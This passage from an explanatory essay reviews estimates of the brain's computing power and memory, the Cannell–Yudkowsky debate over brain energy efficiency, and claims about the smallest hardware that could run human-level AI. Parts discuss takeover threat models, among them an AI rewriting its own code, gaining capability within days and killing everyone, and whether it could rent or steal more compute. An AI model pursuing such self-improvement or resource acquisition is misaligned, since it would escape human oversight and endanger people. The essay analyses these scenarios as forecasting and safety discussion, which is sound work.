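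This result is the best reason in the report to expect a much higher number, but it is weaker than it looks. A more thorough search might find a smaller network, and the brain may not depend on the exact millisecond of every spike. Carlsmith also points out that something can be hard to predict without being able to compute much. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, teaching a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. If that worked, estimates near 10²¹ would deserve far more weight.

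Accounting for learning may not require a much larger estimate. In artificial networks, the most common training method roughly doubles the computation needed for each pass through the network, and several experts thought 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover learning in the brain too. The brain also sends signals in other ways, including through chemicals that spread between cells and through non-neuronal cells called glia. Most of these signals are slower, less precisely targeted or less clearly involved in thinking, so Carlsmith doubts they would add much to the total.

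The estimate depends heavily on counting computation only when a spike arrives at a synapse. A model that updated every synapse 1,000 times a second would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s before adding any complications.

The inputs date from 2020, and some may be wrong. Neuroscientists long accepted that the brain has ten glial cells for every neuron, until better counts found about one. A similar correction to the number of synapses or the firing rate would probably change the estimate by a factor of about ten. An error about dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive their signals, could change the estimate more, because the last row of the table depends on how much computing they do.

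### Three other methods

The "functional" method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales up the computing that job takes to the whole brain. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. He allowed 100 calculations per fibre for each detection of an edge or a movement, with ten detections a second, or 10⁹ calculations per second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

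The retina does more than detect edges and movement, such as adapting to changing light and anticipating where a moving object will be. Carlsmith therefore looked at two newer neural networks that predict the retina's spikes. Extending them to a whole retina would take roughly 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the brain gives anything from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the network and on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy. These estimates vary too much to narrow the mechanistic range. Carlsmith gives a little more weight to similar estimates from the visual cortex, which he takes as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

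The "limit" method uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At body temperature this is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary FLOP erases several bits, so a conventional computer running on 20 watts would perform fewer FLOP/s than that. The method's weakness is that simulating a physical process can take far more operations than the number of bits the process erases. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed bounds of this kind, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive.

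The "communication" method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many connections signals cross per second in the brain, and looked up the ratio of FLOP/s to a similar measure in computers. If the same ratio holds for brains, they are equivalent to between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no particular reason why it should hold, and Carlsmith reports this estimate without having checked it.

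He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He bases this mainly on the mechanistic method and expert opinion, and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. Several of them said that scientists' views on this question can come from gut feeling or the tradition they trained in.

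### Why other estimates differ

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second each. Nearly all of the difference from Carlsmith's lower figures comes from the 200, since the same calculation at one spike per second gives 10¹⁴. In 2005 Kurzweil gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second for simulating a particular person's brain closely enough to preserve the personality. This figure allows 1,000 calculations per spike for what happens inside the dendrites.

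In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford University, estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, meaning to copy its workings in software. Their estimates vary with the level of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that tracks single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants expected the necessary level to lie between a network of spiking neurons (10¹⁸) and a model of the cell's chemistry (10²⁵). These figures are reasonable for copying a particular brain without understanding it, but they are of little use for judging how much computing power a program would need just to be as capable as a brain.

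In 2015, Dettmers estimated that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s. His figure is high because he credited dendrites with a great deal of computing, and it probably helps explain his confidence that computers will never match the brain. Two people who agree about everything in chip engineering can still disagree about whether human-level AI is feasible if one puts the brain at 10²¹ FLOP/s and the other at 10¹⁵.

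### How much the brain stores

FLOP/s measure only speed. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, so his figures alone can't show which real machines would be good enough.

Estimates of what one synapse stores range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits. A 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues put the minimum at 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would store about 59 terabytes, and one with 10¹⁵ about 590. Storing the synapses in the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had, so his program regenerated the connections at every step.

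The brain may know far less than its synapses could hold. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes suggests several reasons:

- The brain has to learn some things many times over. Each small patch of the visual cortex handles its own part of the visual field, so each presumably has to learn separately how to detect an edge. A program can store the method once and use it everywhere.
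- A synapse calculates as well as storing. If a fact about the world plays a part in 1,000 different calculations, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it.
- A learner needs spare room. Much of the brain's capacity may go to keeping track of a huge number of guesses, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one of them builds up.

Byrnes concludes that an adult stores less than about 100 gigabytes of information, which is hundreds of times below the lower synapse-based total. The AI writer Jacob Cannell objected to an earlier draft that memory squeezed into less space takes more resources to use. The objection has some merit, because a program that stores its edge detector once still has to deliver it to every part of the image, and a chip that works on many parts at once may need many copies in its fast memory. Spare memory also matters for any system that has to keep learning. The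 uncertainty about memory is therefore nearly as large as the uncertainty about speed, and it has received much less study.

### Emulating a brain and doing its job

Most of the figures above come from counting the brain's parts and estimating how much computing it would take to imitate them. This method can greatly overstate the computing needed to do what the brain does. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps. It can also get the same answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator's chip as the chip multiplies them, but this takes vastly more work.

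Old video games give some idea of the size of the gap. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011 a programmer struggled to make an exact emulator of it run at full speed on a computer with a clock 1,000 times faster. Less exact emulators had run the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz computers, with small errors that hardly affected play. Another program simulated every component of still older games, and in 2011 the fastest computers could not run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed that way.

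Carlsmith makes the same point by applying his own method to a chip. The Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

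An estimate of the brain's computing could be too high for the same reason. Evolution was limited to slow, unreliable cells, and the brain often seems to use many neurons to represent one quantity. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that computed those variables directly might need much less arithmetic. How much less can't be estimated without knowing what the network is for, and the V100's factor of 200,000 doesn't apply to neurons.

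Estimates can also be too low. A model that leaves out something essential won't match the brain's abilities however fast it runs, and some of the chemistry that happens naturally in brains may take a lot of digital arithmetic to reproduce. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower numbers more persuasive overall, which seems right if the aim is to match what a brain can do rather than how it does it.

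Sparse activity is another problem for anyone who copies the brain neuron by neuron. AI chips reach their advertised speeds by multiplying full blocks of numbers, but each neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and most neurons are silent at any given moment. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one spike a second, the useful work is 10¹⁴ additions a second. A chip that updated every synapse 100 times a second, and also processed nine empty places for every real connection, would perform 10¹⁷ operations a second for the same result. Some chip makers are designing hardware that skips the zeros, and Carlsmith regards the waste as an engineering problem rather than a basic feature of what the brain does. A program that did the brain's job without copying its neurons could avoid much of the waste by using calculations that suit the chip, as today's language models do.

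The hardware threshold is the minimum hardware that the best possible program needs. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a program that works as the brain does, the threshold can't require a higher speed than that. But people who don't have such a program may need far more computing power, or may fail however much they use. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle.

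### Comparison with present chips

The H100's peak speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guesses are precise enough for synapses. Dividing the brain estimates by this speed gives the following.

| Speed needed to match a brain | H100s needed, by speed alone | Brains that Colossus 2 could match |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (low end of the mechanistic range) | 1/200 | 220 million |
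| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (more likely than not enough) | 1/2 | 2.2 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (high end of the mechanistic range) | 50 | 22,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (less than a 10% chance of needing more) | 500,000 | 2 |

Storing a model of the brain can take many more chips than doing its arithmetic. A direct copy with 10¹⁴ synapses, at one byte each, would fill 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. At one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the arithmetic would use only a twentieth of one H100, and fetching the weights would use the bandwidth of about 30. If Byrnes is right about how little information the brain stores, and a program could use that information in compact form, it would fit in the memory of two H100s.

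Estimates of the brain's computation therefore give little support to the claim that human-level AI needs an unattainable amount of hardware. The largest clusters of 2026 are fast enough even if the requirement is 10²¹ FLOP/s. The estimates are much less useful for judging whether suitable hardware will be scarce. If the requirement is 10²¹ FLOP/s, only a few organisations could run even one such system, and their sites would be easy to find. A small company could run one in an ordinary office if it needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and compact memory, and if the software existed.

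## Whether the brain is already near the physical limit

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that if the brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows, machines that match it will have little room left for hardware improvement, and so little room for a sudden leap beyond human ability. If the brain were a million times less efficient than a practical machine could be, he reasons, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and an AI that did its own engineering might make those improvements much faster. If the brain is close to the limit, any such takeoff would have to be slower.

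### Yudkowsky's estimate

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for more than a decade that advanced AI will probably wipe out humanity, estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

Yudkowsky argues that people could in principle build an AI that computes much more efficiently than a brain. He points to the way nerve fibres carry signals. A spike travels along a fibre as charged particles called ions flow through its outer membrane. Before the fibre can fire again, the cell has to use energy to pump thousands of ions back across every stretch of it. Yudkowsky contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel. It may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to perfect it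 and far less time to work on general intelligence.

### Cannell's case

Cannell replies that the energy used for pumping serves a purpose, and he starts with how much energy a reliable bit needs. The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) per erased bit, where one eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. In an ordinary circuit, thermal noise would make a bit held with so little energy wrong nearly half the time. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, give the chance of an error as exp(−E/kT), so it falls very fast as the energy E rises. Cannell puts it at about 1% for 0.1 eV. He calculates that at 1 eV per switch, a whole graphics chip would make only about two errors a month.

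A synapse also scales an incoming signal by its weight, which amounts to a multiplication. It does this in analogue form, by letting more or fewer ions through. The number of ions that get through varies randomly by roughly its own square root. A synapse therefore needs about 256², or 65,000, ions to tell 256 levels apart, which is 8-bit precision. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, 65,000 ions require about 6,500 eV per multiplication. He points out that the predicted number is close to estimates of how many ions actually cross the membrane when a synapse transmits a signal. On this view, the synapse needs the thousands of ions that Yudkowsky considers wasteful in order to be precise.

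Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that moving a bit across each tile takes 0.1 to 1 eV. That is between 10 and 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, about what wires in real chips use. At that rate, the brain's wiring would use as much as 1 watt, and he estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses. He puts the brain's total power use at about 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

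He thinks chips have little room left either, and estimates that present graphics chips are one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit. That roughly agrees with the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, a factor of 207. Chips also use energy to fetch weights from memory, which the brain avoids by storing each weight in the synapse that uses it. If a chip has to fetch a brain's worth of weights from memory 3 centimetres away, each pass through the network uses about 3,000 joules, or 300 kilowatts at 100 passes a second.

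The brain's efficiency matters because of a scenario that Cannell attributes to Yudkowsky, in which an AI of about human level rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient, and uses nanotechnology to kill everyone within days or even hours. Cannell argues that if neither the brain's hardware nor its software is very inefficient, the AI could not improve that much.

### DaemonicSigil's reply

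DaemonicSigil, a user of the online forum LessWrong, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). DaemonicSigil accepts that holding a bit reliably takes far more than 0.02 eV, but says the machine can recover part of that energy when it erases the bit, and that only the Landauer minimum must turn into heat. Cannell took his formula from a paper by the computer scientist Michael Frank, and DaemonicSigil points out that Frank assumes total energy loss in one section only and discusses recovery in the next.

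Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. Even if a digital multiplier discards both of its 8-bit inputs afterwards, it erases only 16 bits, for which the minimum energy is less than 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. If the randomness of analogue signals turned out to be useful for thinking, a digital machine could absorb random bits from the heat around it, which would lower its energy use further.

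Moving a bit, unlike erasing it, doesn't have to dissipate energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using more energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving.

| Operation | Minimum according to Cannell | Minimum according to DaemonicSigil |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one reliable bit | about 1 eV | about 0.02 eV |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers | about 6,000 eV | less than 0.32 eV |
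| Move one bit by one nanometre | 0.1 to 1 eV | none |

The difference in the second row is nearly 20,000-fold, but not all of it depends on exotic technology. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that a bare 8-bit multiplier has about 1,200 transistors, of which 120 switch at a time. At 1 eV per switch, that comes to 120 eV, far below the analogue figure, without any energy recovery. But if each switch also has to charge 240 nanometres of wire, as in current chips, Cannell's rule for wires brings the total to 29,000 eV, or to 1,500 eV with the shortest wires that Ho and colleagues consider possible. So for conventional digital chips, the argument depends mostly on whether the rule for wires is a law of physics.

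### What Cannell meant by the limit

Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, the irreversible kind that people know how to build. Brains and all present chips lose the whole energy of a bit when they erase it. When a commenter objected that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits for computation" sounds much stronger than that, Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation". DaemonicSigil accepted about 1 eV per bit for current technology. They still disagreed about whether a future machine could erase bits reliably at close to 0.02 eV. Cannell insisted that the lower figure applies only to a machine that takes forever or is wrong half the time.

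He also doubts that reversible computers will matter soon. Almost nobody works on them, and he expects them to be large, slow and very sensitive to noise. This forecast is reasonable, but it is a judgement about engineering. As DaemonicSigil says, the laws of thermodynamics have survived several scientific revolutions, while new engineering could overturn a claim that superconducting wires are impractical.

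In a follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell considers whether Yudkowsky's estimate referred to a conventional machine or an ideal reversible one ("foom" is slang for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities). A brain that performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts spends about 600,000 eV on each. A million times less would be roughly 1 eV, too little for a conventional machine to do what a synapse does. Cannell says Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant a conventional machine. If he meant a reversible one, he was right about the physics, but the gain is out of reach for an AI in the near future. Yudkowsky's phrase "thermodynamic limit" fits the reversible reading better. Cannell prefers the conventional reading, because the energy used to pump ions along a fibre would be irrelevant to a machine whose wires lose no energy.

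Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023). He wrote that some 10,000 molecules carry each signal across a synapse, that thousands of ions then flow in and out of the cell, and that none of these steps is reversible. He asked how such a system could be within a factor of 1,000 of the physical limit. Cannell replied that a synapse has to store a weight, multiply by it and update it as the brain learns, all at a precision well above one bit. Yudkowsky answered that this still didn't explain why a synapse needs 10,000 molecules to do so.

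They were partly arguing about different things. Cannell calculated the energy needed for an 8-bit analogue multiplication, and he has some evidence that synapses need that precision. Measurements put the average synapse at around 5 bits, and artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well. But his calculation cannot show that thinking requires 10¹⁴ of these multiplications a second, and a better program might need far fewer.

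### The prize contest

That page had announced a prize for people who checked Cannell's technical claims. The organiser was impressed by *Brain Efficiency* but couldn't tell whether it was correct, and promised to reward entries that advanced the debate, whichever side they took. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), three people won $150 each, and Cannell contributed part of the money.

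- Ege Erdil won for pressing both sides to say exactly where they disagreed. He was also the first to suggest testing the rule for wires on a real cable.
- DaemonicSigil won for a further post, with extensive calculations, on the time and energy it takes to erase a bit.
- Steven Byrnes won for a patient exchange with Cannell about wires, which he later wrote up.

Byrnes rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles that copy a bit from one to the next. In that model, each copy erases an old bit, which takes a minimum amount of energy. But when the voltage rises at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. The parts of the wire never hold different bits, so nothing has to be erased along the way.

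Another participant, spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, applied Erdil's test to a thick coaxial cable. If one watt of signal enters the cable, 94 milliwatts come out 100 metres away, and the rest turns into heat. Even that weaker signal can carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 200 times below the bottom of Cannell's range. Such a cable can't be used inside a chip, and spxtr agreed that chip wires typically use 10 to 100 femtojoules, but attributed this to engineering constraints.

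In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, a reader used ordinary electronics to calculate the capacitance of an idealised chip wire and got about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. Cannell's tile model gives the same number, which he took as support for the model because he thought the chance of a coincidence was practically zero. However, the usual formula for charging a wire explains the measured energies just as well without setting a minimum energy. At 1 volt it gives 130 femtojoules per millimetre, close to Cannell's upper figure. Since the energy depends on the square of the voltage, at 0.1 volts it gives only 1.3 femtojoules per millimetre, well below the 10 that his rule requires.

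The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. A forum contest is weaker evidence than peer review, which the organiser also said the model needed. But Byrnes's argument and the cable calculation both use standard physics that anyone can check, and together they give good reason to treat the energy used by wiring as an engineering limit.

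### The argument from heat

*Brain Efficiency* also uses heat to explain why the brain is as large and slow as it is. Cannell calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. Running a brain-like machine a million times faster, at a billion steps a second, would take 10 megawatts and make it hotter than the surface of the Sun.

These temperatures come from the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation. Several commenters objected that brains and chips don't cool that way. Blood carries heat away from the brain, and metal, air or liquid carries it away from a chip, often to a much larger surface elsewhere. One reader calculated that water flowing at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts. Such a cooling system would be impractical, but it would remove forty times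 the heat that Cannell's fast brain would produce.

Cannell said that his temperatures assumed no cooling, and that the point wasn't central to his case. He was right that a smaller machine is harder to cool. Shrinking a machine saves energy by shortening its wires, but the multiplications still use the same energy, and there is less surface to remove the heat. Cooling is therefore a real problem for designers of compact chips, but it doesn't prevent anyone from spreading the chips over a larger building.

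### Efficiency and total capacity

Even if Cannell is right about all of this, and no machine will ever do more thinking per joule than a brain, a data centre isn't limited by the size of the birth canal or by how much a person can eat. The 946 megawatts that Colossus 2 uses for computing would run about 47 million brains at 20 watts each. Another commenter compared birds and aeroplanes: birds fly very energy-efficiently, but someone who wants to cross the Atlantic quickly takes a plane.

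The commenter habryka made the same objection under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, saying that a superintelligence would "just make a brain the size of a factory". He claimed that 10 to 30 orders of magnitude were available this way, which is too many. A large power station produces about a billion watts, eight orders of magnitude more than a 10-watt brain uses, and all the world's power plants together would add fewer than four more. Still, the factor of 100 million from a single power station is more than enough for his argument.

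Energy is also cheap compared with human labour. Byrnes points out that if an AI with human-level abilities used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost far less than his local minimum wage. Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts, enough for only 250 million such systems at 20 kilowatts each. That limit is real, but 250 million systems working as engineers without rest would be a very large workforce. Both men thought that chips would run short long before power did.

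None of this shows that a larger machine would be proportionally smarter. Cannell estimates that holding one brain-sized network in memory would take about 1,000 graphics chips from 2021, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it at human speed. He expects extra size to bring more knowledge and skill, but not necessarily another leap like the one language gave our ancestors. Even so, a thousand copies of a capable scientist that never sleep and can share everything they learn could do things no single scientist can.

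Cannell thought that existing chips were already powerful enough for human-level AI, but that people didn't yet know the right algorithms. He estimated that each system would need about 1 kilowatt, roughly what a powerful desktop computer draws. He doesn't claim that hardware limits keep people safe, and he calls AI plainly dangerous, though he thinks it is more likely to displace people slowly through economic competition than to kill them in a sudden attack.

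### What remains of the argument

Cannell considers it possible but unlikely that an AI could become vastly more capable within days on the hardware that trained it. New chips take months or years to design and manufacture, and an AI trained on one of the largest clusters could not rent or steal one a thousand times larger, because none exists. Nearly all of the gain over a few days would therefore have to come from software.

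Cannell argues against a huge software gain on the grounds that evolution has searched for good designs for hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly arrived at similar ones. He admits that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. Evolution also searched only among designs that slow neurons can run. One commenter gave the example of a chip that calculates sines. With two clock cycles, it needs an enormous table of stored answers, but with 200 it can work out the answer using almost no memory. The brain may resemble the two-cycle chip, since its neurons manage at most about 1,000 steps a second. Cannell answers that long chains of steps leave most of a chip idle, and that fetching data from far away offsets the gains. That may be true of many tasks, but no law of physics makes it true of every task in science and engineering.

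He also gives a rough minimum time for self-improvement, assuming that each big step requires training a new model from scratch. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he estimates that training a human-level system takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and that each further step takes about ten times more. In 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end graphics chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. At the higher estimate, the first step beyond human level would have taken all of them about ten days. Colossus 2 alone now has the equivalent of 1.1 million such chips, so one company could take that step in about ten days at full speed, or about seven weeks at a fifth of capacity.

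## The smallest computer that could run a human-level system

Cannell thought about 1,000 graphics chips could run about 1,000 brain-sized systems. By his figures, though, one chip could not run a single system, because the network would not fit in the chip's memory. Other people think one gaming computer would be enough, and a few have suggested machines from the 1970s and 1980s.

### What the threshold measures

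The hardware threshold is the least hardware that could run a system of a given ability with the best possible software. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* illustrates the idea with a story in which people recover a wrecked alien probe carrying computer programs of unknown purpose. They have to decide whether any computer is so small and slow that they could safely run the programs on it. The answer depends on what the best possible program could do on that computer, even if no human knows how to write it.

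A short program can still need a large computer. The essay's guess is that 64 kilobytes of code could hold everything needed to train and run a transformer, plus a simple simulation of classical physics, but the program would need a large machine for its data.

The first human-level system will probably need more hardware than the threshold, since its makers will use the first method that works. But it may not need one of the world's largest clusters. Byrnes points out that researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. If a startup or a university group found a much better method, it might reach human level with the machines it already had.

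If one gaming card can run the system at human speed, and training takes twenty times as much computing as a year of that work (the lower of the two ratios Byrnes compares), then twenty cards could do the arithmetic for training in a year. A much higher ratio would make training harder, but it wouldn't change the minimum hardware needed to run the finished system.

### Claims from a 1982 chip to a gaming PC

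Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim. In a written discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher, in late 2021, he said that a superintelligence could probably get human-level thinking at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with clumsier movements. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers' improvements to algorithms eventually levelled off at needing a home computer from 1995. He didn't know whether getting close to that would take them a hundred years or a thousand.

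John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", similarly wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He didn't name a machine, but the Cray-1 supercomputer was one of the fastest of that era.

Byrnes makes a much weaker claim in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He gives a 75% chance that a single January 2023 gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card is enough to run a human-level system at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a 2033 gaming PC could run such a system at a fifth of human speed or faster. By human level he means able to do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allows three years of improvements after people generally know how to build such a system.

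| Claim | Speed | Memory | Who writes the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: an Intel 286 | about 2 million additions a second | up to 16 MB | A superintelligence |
| McCarthy: computers of about 1977 | 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s (Cray-1) | 8 MB (Cray-1) | People who understand how intelligence works |
| Yudkowsky: a home computer from 1995 | about 10⁸ FLOP/s | 8 to 16 MB | People, after a century or a millennium |
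| Byrnes: a gaming PC from 2023 | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 24 GB on the card | People, three years after the method is known |

The gaming PC is nearly a million times faster than the home computer of 1995. Byrnes doesn't try to settle the bolder claims because he thinks they make no practical difference. If a gaming PC is enough, human-level AI could run on machines that many people already own, whether or not a much weaker machine would also be enough. A low threshold would also make possible the scenario that his later essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) calls a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that quickly becomes superintelligent.

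Byrnes knows of no written justification for Yudkowsky's figures, but the conversation with Ngo contains some indirect reasons. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is a poor guide to how much computing an AI needs, just as it is to how many watts an AI needs. He also recalls that large neural networks didn't work for a long time, until researchers found a way around 2006 to train networks with more layers, and he expects other changes of that size. Ngo wasn't convinced, because neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly continuously over decades. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the history, it shows only that today's hardware needs are a bad guide to the minimum, not whether that minimum is a 286 or a machine a thousand times as powerful.

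McCarthy argued that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person, its programmers don't understand the task well enough. Chess programs, for example, searched huge numbers of positions because nobody knew how to limit the search to a few good ones. He called the weakness of the Go programs of 2007 "scandalous" and expected researchers to overcome it eventually. They did within ten years, but with programs that learned from millions of games on powerful hardware. This supports his view that the right method was missing, but doesn't show that a computer from 1977 could have run it.

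### How Byrnes gets to one gaming card

Byrnes treats the brain's computing as an upper limit on what a human-level system would need, assuming people will understand the brain's method well enough to program it directly. He thinks a small team could work out the necessary details by trial and error, though some people expect this to be very hard because evolution has had so long to fine-tune the brain. He doesn't expect AI to use a much cleverer method than the brain's, but he thinks some of the brain's machinery exists only because neurons are slow. His main example is the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons.

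For speed, he starts from Carlsmith's estimate and takes numbers near the bottom of the range. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because the higher number seems to be based on all neurons having as many synapses as the large ones in the cortex. He also allows only one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse. In one published model of these large neurons, a group of neighbouring synapses has an effect only if they all receive spikes together, and any one such group is enough to produce the effect. A computer could imitate that with a few ANDs and ORs, which are much simpler than multiplication.

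This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes thinks the true requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program wouldn't have to imitate neurons, though he admits he gives no justification for that number. Others think the requirement is higher. The researcher known online as davidad has argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 such cards.

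Memory is the more unusual part of the argument. It goes as follows:

- At least a tenth of the cortex mostly stores things that a language model also knows, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip.
- GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which Byrnes thinks would compress to about 100 GB.
- He guesses that GPT-3 knows about 100 times as much of this material as any person does, so a person's share is about 1 GB.
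- If that is a tenth of what the cortex stores, the whole cortex stores about 10 GB.

As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB, and that rate seems high to him.

One commenter objected that the comparison assumes its conclusion, since nobody had shown that a 2022 language model contained all the information that human-level language requires. Byrnes answered that people outdo such models mainly at working out things they don't already know, which he attributes mostly to how people learn rather than how much they have stored. If working things out instead depends on a large store of general lessons from experience, the 10 GB estimate could be far too low.

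The card's bandwidth is 1,000 GB/s, so it could read all 10 GB a hundred times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely fast enough for human-speed thought. People don't seem to search their whole memory for every thought. For example, someone may look at a painting without recalling a similar drawing from school, then recognize the similarity when a friend mentions the drawing.

### Whether the corrected estimate still fits

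In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew the 10 GB figure after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes is now comfortable saying only that an adult stores less than about 100 GB.

At 100 GB, the system would no longer fit in the memory of one card. Byrnes had assumed 16 GB of memory, and the RTX 4090 has 24 GB. Five RTX 4090s could hold it, and if each one read its own 20 GB, together they could read all 100 GB 50 times a second. An enthusiast could still own such a machine, but it would be more than the ordinary gaming PC of the original claim.

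With a single card, most of the knowledge would have to stay in the PC's main memory, which can exceed 100 GB. The link between main memory and the card carries about 32 GB/s. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds, a guess Byrnes uses elsewhere in the essay, the link could deliver about 10 GB per thought. The system could then run at human speed as long as each thought needed no more than about a tenth of the stored knowledge, beyond what was already on the card. The painting example suggests that people need much less than that, but nobody knows whether a program could find the knowledge it needed in time.

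The correction may also be larger than necessary. Byrnes estimates that 9,000 books would take up about 3 GB if Peek's brain stored them as compressed text. Byrnes raised the limit partly because Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and may have remembered what the pages looked like. But a scientist doesn't need to memorise phone books, and a computer can store books on a disk.

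Byrnes may also have underestimated the short-term memory a running system needs to keep track of what it is currently thinking about. He expects this to take little space because the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons, but at one byte per neuron that is 20 GB, which would nearly fill the card. He would presumably reply that a program needn't keep a record for every neuron, since he expects it to replace whole groups of neurons with a few simple operations.

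He kept his estimates of 75% and 85% after the correction, saying he had already allowed for errors of this kind. That is defensible for a claim about machines people can keep at home. For a single RTX 4090, 75% now looks high, because the system would have to need little arithmetic and also be able to keep most of its knowledge in slower memory.

### The case for a thousand chips

Byrnes lists the ways in which he is most likely to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, starting with the most plausible:

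- Researchers may miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient, make up for it with far more hardware, and still not have found it a few years later.
- There may be a problem that he, or anyone, hasn't thought of.
- His argument about memory may be confused, and a human-level system may need 10 to 100 terabytes, as a count of synapses would suggest.
- Researchers may settle on a needlessly complicated program in which a small part does all the useful work. He considers this unlikely to last three years.

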